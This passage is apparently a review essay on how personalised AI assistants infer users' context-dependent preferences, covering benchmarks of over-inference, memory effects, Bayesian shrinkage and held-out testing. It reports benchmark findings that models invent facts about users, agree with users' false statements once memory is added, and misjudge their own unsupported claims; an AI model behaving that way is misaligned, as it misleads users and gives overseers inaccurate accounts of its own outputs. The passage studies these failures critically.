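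Lasting differences between people have a modest effect. Li and colleagues found that the content of a prompt explained about 27% of the variation in harm ratings, while the raters' traits explained about 2%. Interactions between traits and content were small, and their statistical significance is unsurprising with 15,000 ratings. Personalised models still predicted individuals' ratings better, so it would be a mistake to treat all disagreement as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict from such traits who would be inconsistent, so a developer cannot easily screen those people out in advance.

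### Stressed raters and the opposite mistake

A rater's state could also affect many labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label data under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of the labels come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the share of labels favouring that answer rises by 3 points (0.2 × 15), for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and training a chatbot to score well could amplify it.

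Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and their numbers are only illustrations. They have no data from raters, and most of the evidence they cite about stress comes from content moderators. One of their five predictions is that raters will increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material. Testing this prediction would require private records from AI companies.

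Their proposed pilot would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, from successive stages of training, and measure whether emotional validation is concentrated in replies about distress, loneliness or loss. Finding that concentration would show only that the measure can detect the pattern, not that stressed raters caused it.

The same model of rating illustrates the opposite error, in which a learner averages away a real context effect. Suppose someone prefers a comforting answer to a practical one 80% of the time when upset, but only 30% of the time when calm, and is upset during a fifth of their ratings. Overall, they choose the comforting answer

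0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

of the time. A reward model that does not record their state will score the practical answer higher, and a chatbot trained on it will tend to give practical answers to people who are upset. More ratings would make the 40% more precise without revealing the problem. If the learner did record when this person was upset, 200 choices would be plenty to reveal a gap of 50 points.

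## Do AI systems that model their users read too much into context?

To catch a system inferring a false context effect, a tester has to know that the user's preference does not depend on the context. The main tests of AI systems that model their users look for three related mistakes instead: making claims about a user that the evidence doesn't support, applying a true fact about the user where it is irrelevant, and explaining the user's choices by the wrong feature.

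### Inventing facts about a user

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures over-inference, or attributing traits or preferences to a user that the evidence does not support. Its benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 fictional people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. A model receives only three facts about each person, usually covering their job and one or two hobbies, and then performs six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift for the person or describing their home.

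A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as the judge. It extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses of 12 models and put each claim into one of four categories:

| Category | Example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates what the user said | A user who loved climbing last weekend enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: takes one common-sense step | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl | 32.5% |
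| Stereotype: relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 10.5% |
| Fabricated: has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone adventurous | 31.1% |

The last two categories count as over-inference. Their share of claims ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. The rate was higher for people who fitted the stereotype of their job (45%) than for people who defied it (37%).

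To check the judge, one person sorted 400 of the claims without seeing its labels. The two chose the same category for 90% of the claims and agreed on whether a claim was over-inference for 95%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for the four categories and 0.90 for over-inference alone. The judge labelled slightly fewer claims as over-inference than the person did. If the same pattern of disagreement held across the full set, using the person's labels would raise the average rate of over-inference from about 42% to about 45%.

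### Did the tasks demand invention?

This check shows that the judge and the person applied the rules similarly, but the rules are debatable. One of the prompts was "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like". Someone who asks this of an assistant that knows three unrelated facts about them is inviting a guess. The rules count a claim as over-inference even if the task requires it. For example, they treat "the user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated when the user has just asked for a weekend itinerary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their figures an upper bound for tasks that presuppose such claims.

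The results for each task support part of the objection. Over-inference was most common in descriptions of homes (58%) and letters of recommendation (48%), which are hard to write convincingly without inventing some achievements. These two tasks produced 40% of the claims and just over half of the over-inference. Without them, the overall rate falls from 42% to 34%. When the researchers asked the models just to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

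So the range of 35% to 49% describes what models write when a task pushes them beyond the evidence. They assert much less when asked directly what they know. But the objection does not fully explain the gift task, where 27% of claims were over-inference even though a model can choose a gift using only the hobbies the user mentioned. A guess can also do harm later if the assistant saves it as a fact and acts on it.

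A fairer test is to give a model a task that needs a missing fact and see whether it makes one up. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in a benchmark built from records of social media use. Given a user's full history, GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 47%. When the models instead read a short summary of the user that they had written themselves, GPT-5.5 fell to 83% and Gemini rose to 72%. Models can therefore avoid inventing facts much of the time, but how often they invent them depends on the model and the form of its memory.

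### Can models catch their own guesses?

Sun and colleagues also asked each model to classify the claims in its own responses. Models with lower rates of over-inference by their own classification tended to have higher rates according to the judge. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate by its own classification, 13%, but the highest according to the judge, 49%. Kimi K2.5's rate was 58% by its own classification and 43% according to the judge.

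Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the self-reported and judged rates was −0.60. The 95% interval ran from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The correlation weakens to −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models with the lowest self-reported rates. The data do show that models apply the categories with very different strictness, so a low number of self-reported unsupported claims is not a good reason for a developer to pick a model.

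A model's reports about itself can still help find its worst responses. Given one response with more over-inference than is typical for that model and one with less, the model's own classification ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a small pilot, the researchers let models update a stored user profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. GPT-5.4 nano replaced most of its profile each round and ended with 15 attributes.

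The pilot used only two fictional people, instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and counted every inference, whether or not the evidence supported it. The growth alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem. The failure to remove contradicted entries is more worrying, because an assistant that keeps such entries would also keep a false context effect after the user's later choices contradicted it.

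### Applying history where it is irrelevant

A model can answer badly even when its memory of a user is correct, if it treats that memory as relevant to everything. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test items based on long conversations involving 20 people. Some items test whether a model brings up personal details when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the difference between two internet protocols. Others test whether it agrees with the user's false statements, or gives nearly the same answer to different questions.

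Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. Without memory, for example, GPT-4o-mini almost never brought up personal details when answering unrelated questions, scoring 99.9 out of 100. It scored 77.6 with simple retrieval, which looks up stored text similar to the question, and 38.0 with MemU, which organises memories into a fuller picture of the user.

To find the cause, the researchers first measured how similar the retrieved memories were to the questions. Even when a question was unrelated to the stored memories, the memory systems returned many entries, most with low similarity. The researchers then measured the models' attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of its input as it produces an answer. The models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

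A stricter similarity threshold would remove only some irrelevant memories. For test questions that resembled the user's interests but weren't about the user, MemU retrieved memories with an average similarity of around 80%. The attention results fit the idea that memories reduce the question's influence on the response, but they don't prove it, since a model can attend to something without relying on it.

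Some of the fall in scores is also unsurprising, because a model without memory can't mention irrelevant memories, and answers tailored to one person will resemble each other. The results on false statements are harder to dismiss, because the truth of a statement does not depend on who makes it. With simple retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' factual errors fell from 81.0 to 38.6.

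Hu and colleagues tested six models, all now old: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three versions of Qwen3. The newer models in PersonaMem-v3 did not all respond to memory the same way. On three tests of whether a model holds back personal information, replacing the full history with a summary lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75% to 71% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57% to 70%. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because PersonaMem-v3 compared two ways of giving a model the user's history, whereas OP-Bench compared models with and without it.

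The kind of information mattered more than the amount. Adding 40 posts about sensitive events to the summaries lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2.5 points and Gemini's by 5.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed them by less than a point.

### Missing context that matters

The newest models also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a situation that should change their answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's stored preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. The situations differed in, for example, the user's budget, companions, or physical or emotional state.

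In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, the user has only enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when it chose from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

This was typical. When writing their own answers, the models responded appropriately to both situations in only 4% to 18% of the scored pairs, and applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. Models generated the situations and judged the answers, so the rates depend partly on how those models determine when a preference should apply.

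Models can also miss lasting changes in a user's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) found that models failed to infer such changes even when they could see every relevant conversation. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. In PersonaMem-v3, 26% to 51% of answers relied on an outdated preference, depending on the system.

A model with these failures can still show false context effects, because it can ignore what a user says about today's situation while relying on a pattern it wrongly inferred from the past. The failures are common, and a developer who only trains a model to respond less to context could make them worse.

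### When an irrelevant profile changes the answer

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, came closer to testing for a false context effect, because they varied the context while the right answer stayed the same. They gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how someone called Kevin would most likely feel about an unexpected promotion. They removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was asking. Before each test, they gave the model either no user profile or a profile of someone with social advantages or disadvantages.

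Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 91% of the questions correctly without a profile, 80% with an advantaged profile and 77% with a disadvantaged one. Most of its decline therefore came from the presence of a profile, and a smaller part from the user's social position.

The count of 11 makes the effect look more uniform than it was. Some of the significant changes were tiny, including a half-point fall for Phi-4-mini, and GPT-OSS 20B improved by about six points. Only 33 of the original 42 questions remained after exclusions, so each question was worth three points.

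In terms of the choice formula, the true value of b was zero, but the models behaved as if it were not. However, they were judging a stranger's feelings rather than the user's preference, and the context was a fixed profile rather than a passing mood. The models also hadn't learned the effect from the user's choices, but presumably from training, so we can't infer much from this result about how often models find chance patterns in a log like Maya's.

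### Learning the style instead of the value

Another test, *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), examines what models learn from a person's choices when two explanations fit equally well. Models saw a series of choices in which a value always went together with a surface feature. For example, a user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that acts fairly and writes informally. The user could care about avoiding harm, like formal writing, or both.

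The researchers then swapped the styles. The model had to predict whether the same user would choose an agent that avoids harm but writes informally, or one that acts fairly and writes formally. Predicting the first means the model has generalised from the value, and predicting the second means it has generalised from the style.

Nine older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, generalised from the value 30% of the time on average and followed the style about 70%. Every model generalised from the value less often than the 50% expected from guessing.

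The figure of 0.30 measures which explanation the models favour when the user's choices can't show which is right, so it is not an error rate. The rate barely changed with more examples, from 0.31 with the fewest to 0.30 with 20 or 40. This is expected when the value and the style always appear together, since each new choice supports both explanations equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a "worst-case" scenario and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

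Telling the models to generalise from the value raised the rate only to 0.33. This is stronger evidence of a weakness, because the instruction specifies which explanation to use. When the researchers named the values, the models matched them to the options accurately, so they seem to have trouble working out which value a set of choices has in common. People did not take the same test in the human checks, so it is unclear whether they would do much better.

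Style is a feature of the options, not the context, so the benchmark does not measure false context effects. It does show how a model might handle confounding. For example, a model that favours whichever explanation is easiest to see may attribute the behaviour of the phone user from the first section to the evening instead of the device.

### When is a repeated pattern enough?

To guard against over-inference, Jiang and colleagues required repeated evidence when they built the user profiles for PersonaMem-v3. They had GPT-5.5 suggest up to three preferences that might explain each clear sign of interest or dislike, expecting many of the suggestions to be wrong. Each later event that supported a suggestion added 1 point if it was an explicit action, such as a like, or 0.5 if it was implicit, such as watching a video for a long time. Contradictory events counted against the suggestion. A lasting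 preference generally needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed 3.

This should remove many one-off guesses, but a fixed number of points is hard to interpret unless we know how many chances the user had to earn them. The average user had more than 4,000 recorded events. Twenty likes for cooking videos are good evidence of a special interest if the feed showed 25 of them, and much weaker evidence if it showed 2,000.

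The benchmark's histories are also poor evidence of real context effects within one person. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's history from the pool. If some of those people were mostly active in the evening and others in the morning, the artificial user could appear to want different things at different times of day, even if none of the real people did. This is the same kind of mixture as in Heckman's urns, and repeated observations would only make the pattern look more reliable. The benchmark can still test whether a model respects a profile.

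### Do users notice?

Users' reactions might expose a false context effect if users could tell when an assistant had misread them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind on how people react to personalisation. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of a survey the participant had filled in, and one had no personal information.

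Participants rated the two personalised versions 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher on how well the chatbot knew them and tailored its answers. But they did not find these versions significantly more useful, competent or appropriate, and they did not feel closer to the chatbot when using them. All three versions seemed more useful to participants as the days went by.

Participants were also less willing to take advice from the personalised versions on the first day. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on then, so participants can't have been reacting to anything it remembered. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference.

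The trial did not check whether the chatbots' picture of each person was correct, so it can't show whether people would notice if it were wrong. It found that people can feel an assistant knows them without finding its advice more useful. Developers should therefore not take a user's sense of being understood as evidence that an inferred context effect is real.

### A test with no effect to find

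None of these studies gives a model a history in which the person's mood varies but their preference does not, and then counts the context effects the model infers. PairPref comes closest, because it holds a preference fixed and varies the situation, but it rewards models for changing their answers, whereas a test for false context effects would reward them for giving the same answer.

Researchers could start with simulated users like Maya, whose choices do not depend on any of the recorded context features. They would give the model each user's log and ask whether the user's preference depended on any of those features. They would then have the model answer the same new request twice, once with the user labelled "tired" and once "rested". Both tests are needed because the models in MirageBench were far more careful when asked what they could infer than when writing for a user.

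Researchers could compare a model's rate with that of ordinary significance tests, which find at least one false effect in about 79% of such logs, or about 5% with the stricter threshold. With 400 simulated users, they could measure the model's rate to within about 5 percentage points.

A model might also shorten its answers for tired users because it already associates tiredness with wanting less to read. To separate this association from overfitting, researchers could repeat the test with meaningless labels such as "state K" in place of "tired". Any context effect the model inferred from those labels would have to come from the log.

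The test would also need users with real context effects, or a model that ignored context would get a perfect score. Some of these users could be 40 percentage points more likely to choose the short answer when tired, and others 40 points less likely, so a model could not succeed by relying on a stereotype. In a log of 200 choices, a 40-point gap is nearly six times the standard error, so a careful model should rarely miss it.

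Finally, researchers could keep each user's choices the same and change only the number of recorded features, from 5 to 30 to 60. If a model inferred more false effects as the number grew, the extra features would be the cause.

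## How large should an inferred context effect be taken to be?

An assistant that finds a gap between a user's evening choices and their other choices can assume that the true effect is probably smaller than the observed one, rather than accepting the gap in full or ignoring it. How much smaller depends on how noisy the observation is. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

### Shrinking one effect

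Suppose a user, Leo, picks the short answer in 54 of 100 evening choices and 39 of 100 choices at other times. The gap is 15 points, with a standard error of about 7.1. Before looking at Leo's log, the assistant also needs a prior, which describes how large such effects tend to be. Suppose its prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, so only about one effect in 20 is larger than 10 points in either direction.

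Let y be the observed gap, s its standard error, and τ the standard deviation of the prior. By Bayes' theorem, the most plausible true effect θ is the one that minimises

(y − θ)²/s² + θ²/τ²

The first term grows as θ moves away from the data, and the second grows as θ moves away from zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = y × τ²/(τ² + s²)

For Leo, τ² is 25 and s² is about 50, so the estimate is 15 × 25/75 = 5 points. The remaining uncertainty, or posterior standard deviation, is

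1/√(1/τ² + 1/s²) = 1/√(0.04 + 0.02) ≈ 4 points

There is still about an 11% chance that the effect runs the other way.

Leo picked short answers 54% of the time in the evening, which at face value means he prefers them then. With a 5-point effect, his estimated rate of picking them becomes about 49% in the evening and 44% at other times, so the assistant should keep giving him long answers at all hours.

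The estimate shrinks less when there is more data. If the same 15-point gap came from 2,000 choices, s² would be 5 and the estimate would be 12.5 points. Shrinkage also corrects the winner's curse. If the prior is right, the true effects behind 15-point gaps in the original, smaller sample average 5 points, whether the assistant checked one feature or picked the largest gap among 30.

### Learning the prior from many effects

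Leo's estimate depends heavily on the width of the prior. It would be about 1 point if the prior's standard deviation were 2 points, 10 points if it were 10, and about 13 points if it were 20.

A hierarchical model estimates this width from many effects. Observed gaps vary partly because the true effects differ and partly because of noise, so their variance is roughly τ² + s². Suppose 1,000 users each have a log like Leo's, and the variance of their evening gaps is 75. Noise accounts for 50, which leaves 25 for the true effects, so τ is 5. The model can also estimate the average effect and shrink each user's estimate towards that instead of towards zero. If the average user were 4 points more likely to choose short answers in the evening, Leo's estimate would be about 7.7 points. This compromise between one estimate for everyone and a separate estimate for each person is also called partial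 pooling.

The same method works across the features in one log. Maya has no context effects, so her 30 gaps should have a variance of about 50, all of it noise, and the model would shrink them almost to zero. In a somewhat unlucky log, the variance might be 63. The model would then estimate τ² as 13 and shrink a 16-point gap to about 3 points. More irrelevant features would give the model a better estimate of how much of the variation is noise.

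For this reason, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model usually makes a separate correction for many tests unnecessary. The usual corrections only widen the interval around each estimate, while partial pooling moves the estimate. Pooling also reduces the uncertainty, but by less, so the ratio of estimate to uncertainty falls by a factor of √(1 + s²/τ²). For Leo, it falls from 2.1 to 1.2. His gap would have to reach 24 points to pass the usual threshold of 1.96, close to the 22 points that a strict correction for 30 features would require.

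They tested this with simulations based on experiments in eight schools that coached pupils for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The true effects of coaching had a standard deviation of 5 points, which was small compared with the noise. Each simulation compared all 28 pairs of schools. The ordinary analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and the hierarchical model did so in 5%. The significant differences were in the right direction only 63% of the time with the ordinary analysis, compared with 89% with the hierarchical model. However, the hierarchical model found far fewer differences, with 0.5% of all comparisons significant instead of 7%.

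Partial pooling can find more true differences when they are large. When Gelman and colleagues compared maths scores across US states, their hierarchical model identified more differences than a standard correction did.

They argue partly that effects in social science are rarely exactly zero, so errors of sign and size matter more than false positives. This is less convincing for context features, since whether Maya's last session ended abruptly may not affect what she wants. They accept that a conventional correction may be reasonable when true effects are close to zero, as in the survey of attractive parents discussed earlier. A hierarchical model can still handle such cases by learning a very narrow prior. But it will estimate a small effect rather than none, so a developer who needs to limit false findings still needs a formal test.

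The model also assumes that there is no prior reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. Gelman and colleagues warn against making this assumption about 120 combinations of sex, race, treatment and outcome. Similarly, a developer should not assume that the effect of illness is about as large as the effect of the day of the week.

### A few large effects or many small ones

A normal prior, the bell curve used above, suits a person whose choices depend slightly on many things. It shrinks every equally noisy gap by the same fraction, so it would cut a 30-point gap in Leo's log to 10 points. A sparse prior fits better if most features have no effect and a few have large ones. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) compares two popular methods of this kind.

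The lasso replaces the squared penalty θ²/τ² with one proportional to the size of θ. Its estimate is the most plausible value under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. When features are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every gap toward zero by a fixed amount and sets gaps smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

The horseshoe prior's width for each effect is the product of an individual width and a width shared by all the effects. A small shared width pulls most estimates close to zero, but a strong effect can have a large individual width, which leaves its estimate almost unchanged.

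The table applies each method to gaps with a standard error of 7.1 points. The normal and lasso priors both have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the horseshoe's shared width corresponds to about three real effects among 30 features.

| Observed gap | Normal prior | Lasso | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 15.9 | 25 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 25.9 | 37 |

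The horseshoe prior looks like the better starting point for most people's context effects, since no effect is most likely but a sizeable one is possible. A single log may be too small to show which pattern a person has. Statisticians sometimes recommend a "bet on sparsity", which means assuming that few effects are real, because no method does uniformly well when many are. Bhadra and colleagues point out that a newer method called LAVA weakens this argument, because it matches the lasso when effects are few and the normal prior when they are many.

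The lasso's exact zeros are easy to over-interpret. When features are correlated, a few more observed choices could change which ones it keeps, for example from "evening" to "tired". Its estimates can be accurate, but the full range of values that its prior implies is a poor guide to how uncertain they are.

Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, argue that common default settings for the horseshoe leave more effects unshrunk than people usually expect to be real. They propose setting the shared width from the expected number of real effects. They also warn that the horseshoe may not shrink very large coefficients enough. If Maya was ill for four choices and picked the short answer every time, the best-fitting effect of illness in the choice formula is infinite, and a prior that barely shrinks large effects may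 leave the estimate too large. Their "regularized horseshoe" applies some minimum shrinkage even to the largest effects.

### When to allow combinations of features

An assistant can also limit which effects it considers. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2013) describes two forms of a common rule for this. The strong form allows a combination such as "evening and tired" only if both features also have effects of their own, while the weak form requires this of at least one. If three of Maya's 30 features have effects of their own in the model, the strong form reduces the number of possible pairs from 435 to 3, and the weak form to 84.

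One reason for the rule is what the choice formula would assume without the main effect. If we kept the context effect b but dropped the overall preference d, we would be assuming that the user is exactly indifferent whenever the feature is absent. That could be true, but it would be a strange default.

Another reason is statistical power. David Cox argued that features with large main effects are more likely to have appreciable interactions. Suppose Maya is 40 percentage points more likely to want a short answer when it is evening and she is tired than in the other three combinations of these features, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature then has an average effect of 20 points, so the assistant has a good chance of noticing both features before it considers the pair.

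The rule also lets a system measure fewer things. Bien and colleagues used the levels of eight fatty acids to predict where olive oils came from. With five nonzero coefficients, a model that followed the strong rule used four of the measurements on average, and an unrestricted one used six. An assistant that needed fewer features would have to make fewer debatable decisions about how to code someone's mood.

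Their method enforces the rule by capping the total size of each feature's interactions at a measure of that feature's main effect. *Hierarchical sparsity priors for regression models* (2013) describes a softer version, which shrinks an interaction heavily when the main effects of its features are small but does not forbid it.

The rule fails when two features matter only in combination. A listener might want podcasts on weekday mornings and weekend evenings, and music at other times. If all four situations are equally common, neither the time of day nor the day of the week has an effect on average, so the assistant would never consider the two together.

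### How shrinkage goes wrong

A prior learned from the crowd can erase a real effect in an unusual person. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) gives a formula for the point at which shrinkage starts to do harm. When the prior is centred on zero, shrinkage reduces a person's expected squared error only if their true effect is no larger than

τ × √(2 + s²/τ²)

For a log like Leo's, this is 5 × √4 = 10 points. Someone with a true effect of 30 points would get an estimate of 10 on average, with a typical error of about 20 points, compared with 7 without shrinkage. Shrinkage would still make the model more accurate for users as a whole, so the problem would not show up in an average accuracy score. With 2,000 choices, this person's average estimate would rise to 25 points.

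Efron and Morris shrank baseball players' results towards the group average, which reduced the total squared prediction error from 0.086 to 0.027, as *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* (2014) recounts. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because the method should suit him less well. When the 2014 paper made Clemente's record even better, the method shrank everyone's results less. One exceptional user could similarly make an assistant treat noise in everyone else's logs as real effects.

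One remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move an estimate. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) discusses estimators of this kind, which limit both the largest error and the average error. With a cap of 10 points, Leo's estimate would still be 5, but a 40-point gap would become 30 instead of 13.

Even average accuracy can suffer if the size of people's effects is related to how precisely the model can measure them. For example, heavy users of an assistant might have stable preferences, while occasional users turn to it only in unusual moods. The model would then learn a narrow prior from the heavy users' precise estimates and shrink the occasional users' noisier estimates so much that it would miss their real effects.

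Shrinkage also does not remove confounding, because it discounts an estimate only for noise. Suppose the phone user from the first section shows a false evening effect of 10 points. After 20,000 choices, the standard error would be only 0.7 points, and the prior used for Leo would reduce the estimate only to 9.8 points.

Shrinkage can introduce confounding into a model that had avoided it. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) calls this "regularization-induced confounding". Suppose the phone raises the chance of a short answer by 20 points, the evening has no effect of its own, and the user is on the phone for 80% of evening choices and 20% of others. A model that includes both features can separate their effects. But if it shrinks the phone's effect to 10 points and does not shrink the evening's, it attributes part of the remaining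 10 points to the evening, which then appears to have an effect of 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

The risk is greatest when a feature strongly predicts the context but only weakly predicts the choice, because a strong prior may remove the feature. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) notes that this can bias estimates even when the model has the right form. The 2016 paper solves this by modeling what drives the context together with what drives the choice, so that the prior doesn't discard the features needed to separate them.

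### Pooling across users in reward models

Developers of personalised reward models also use data from other users to help estimate each user's preferences, because most users provide little data. In PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations, participants average fewer than six conversations each.

The method in *One Adapts to Any* combines a few shared scoring functions and gives each user their own weights. All users' weights start from the same values and are adjusted slightly to fit each user's choices. Training sets the starting values so that the adjusted weights predict the user's other choices well. As with shrinkage, someone with little data stays near the common starting point. For new PRISM users, the method predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, compared with 64.2% for one model shared by everyone and 63.1% for weights fitted separately to each user. Ignoring individual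 differences therefore worked better than estimating them without pooling, and pooling worked slightly better than either.

Accuracy for the 10% of users with the lowest scores was about 38%, which is below chance. Because the researchers picked out this group by its low scores, some of its members were probably unlucky in a short test. The low accuracy might also reflect unusual preferences that the model had erased.

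*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the formula used for Leo. Its model represents each user's preferences as a range of possibilities, gives more weight to more informative choices, and uses a prior learned from all users. On new PRISM users, its advantage over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when it had only one example per user. Replacing the learned prior with a standard bell curve lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.6 points on PRISM. The model's predicted probabilities on PRISM were also more realistic, differing from the actual frequencies by 2.7 points on average, compared with 8.4 for a non-personalised model.

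Another approach uses data from similar users rather than from everyone. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write scoring criteria for a user and rate answers against those criteria. Averaging 16 such ratings gave 66.7% accuracy on PRISM. Adding ratings based on eight similar users raised accuracy to 68.1%, but using 16 similar users lowered it to 64.6%. Using eight similar users without the person's own history gave only 57.7%.

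Similar users may have added very little, because averaging 32 ratings based only on the user's own history gave 67.7%, which is within the margin of error of the best result. The method also gives similar users as a group the same weight as the user, however long the user's history is. Shrinkage would reduce the group's influence as the user's history grew.

A model can also appear to personalise while barely using the person's preferences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that the user seemed to have the opposite tastes, the models kept 86% of the predictions they had originally got right. The examples still greatly improved accuracy on the training data, so the models were using them, perhaps by recognising the topics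 of earlier questions. The researchers' alternative method, which starts from shared weights and adjusts some of them after each comparison, improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over existing methods.

These gains may not carry over to other users. In *Personalized RewardBench*, reward models fine-tuned for personalisation on other data mostly scored below general-purpose ones. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, and the methods had to be adapted to it. Giving general-purpose models a user's raw history also made them less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the answer.

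Most of this work pools people's overall preferences, not their context effects, which usually take far more data to estimate. Lee and colleagues leave adapting to different contexts for future research, but P-GenRM writes a new description of the user for each situation. With OpenAI's o3, this approach predicted 63.9% of PRISM choices, compared with 58.5% for a method with one fixed description. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether users' preferences changed between situations.

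## How is an inferred context effect tested on held-out data?

Shrinkage reduced Leo's 15-point evening gap to an estimate of 5 points, but it could not show whether he has an evening effect. To find out, the assistant needs choices that were not used to infer the effect. Held-out replication means testing one fixed, previously stated effect on such choices.

### Fixing the claim first

The developer first writes down the effect and its direction: Leo picks the short answer more often in the evening than at other times. The developer then specifies how to code the context and which choices to count. "Evening" might mean 6 p.m. to midnight in Leo's local time, and the test might count every choice for which he opened both answers. If the developer leaves any of this undecided, the problem of forking paths returns.

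The developer also needs to decide the smallest effect that would be useful to detect. Leo picked the short answer 46.5% of the time overall. If the evening raises that share and other times lower it by the same amount, his evening share passes 50% only when the gap between the two exceeds 7 points. A smaller effect wouldn't change which answer the assistant should give him, so the developer might decide to look for effects of at least 10 points.

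The developer then freezes the claim, the coding, the sample size and the decision rule, and reserves a block of future choices for the test. Random rows from the existing log would not work, because neighbouring days share the same drifting moods and tastes. The assistant should not act on the suspected effect until the block is full, because putting the short answer first every evening, for example, could itself create the gap.

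Finally, the developer runs the test once. Suppose the block contains 392 choices in each context, which gives the gap a standard error of about 3.6 points. A sensible rule has three outcomes:

| Gap in the reserved block | Decision | Chance if there is no effect | Chance if the true effect is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 points | Keep the effect | 2.5% | 80% |
| 3 to 7 points | Shrink it and don't act on it | 17.5% | 17.5% |
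| Below 3 points | Drop it | 80% | 2.5% |

The gap's 95% interval excludes zero when the gap is above 7 points, and excludes an effect of 10 points when the gap is below 3. A gap between 3 and 7 points is consistent with both no effect and a 10-point effect.

An estimate that passes this test still needs some shrinkage. When the true effect is 10 points, passing estimates average about 11, so the winner's curse is much milder than in a small log. If Leo's new gap were 12 points, combining it with his original log and the prior from the last section would give an estimate of about 9.

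This procedure guards against chance but not confounding. If Leo reads on his phone in the evening, and wants short answers because he is on his phone, the gap will reappear in every block of data the developer holds out.

### How many choices a test needs

The figure of 392 comes from a standard formula. Let d be the true difference between the two contexts, and suppose the person picks each answer about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of choices needed in each context is

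n = 2 × 0.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 3.92/d²

The 0.84 puts the true effect far enough above the usual 1.96 threshold that 80% of estimates pass it. The table converts the results into time for one user who makes ten choices a day, split evenly between the contexts.

| True difference | Choices in each context | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 20 days |
| 10 points | 392 | 2.6 months |
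| 5 points | 1,568 | 10 months |
| 3 points | 4,356 | 2.4 years |
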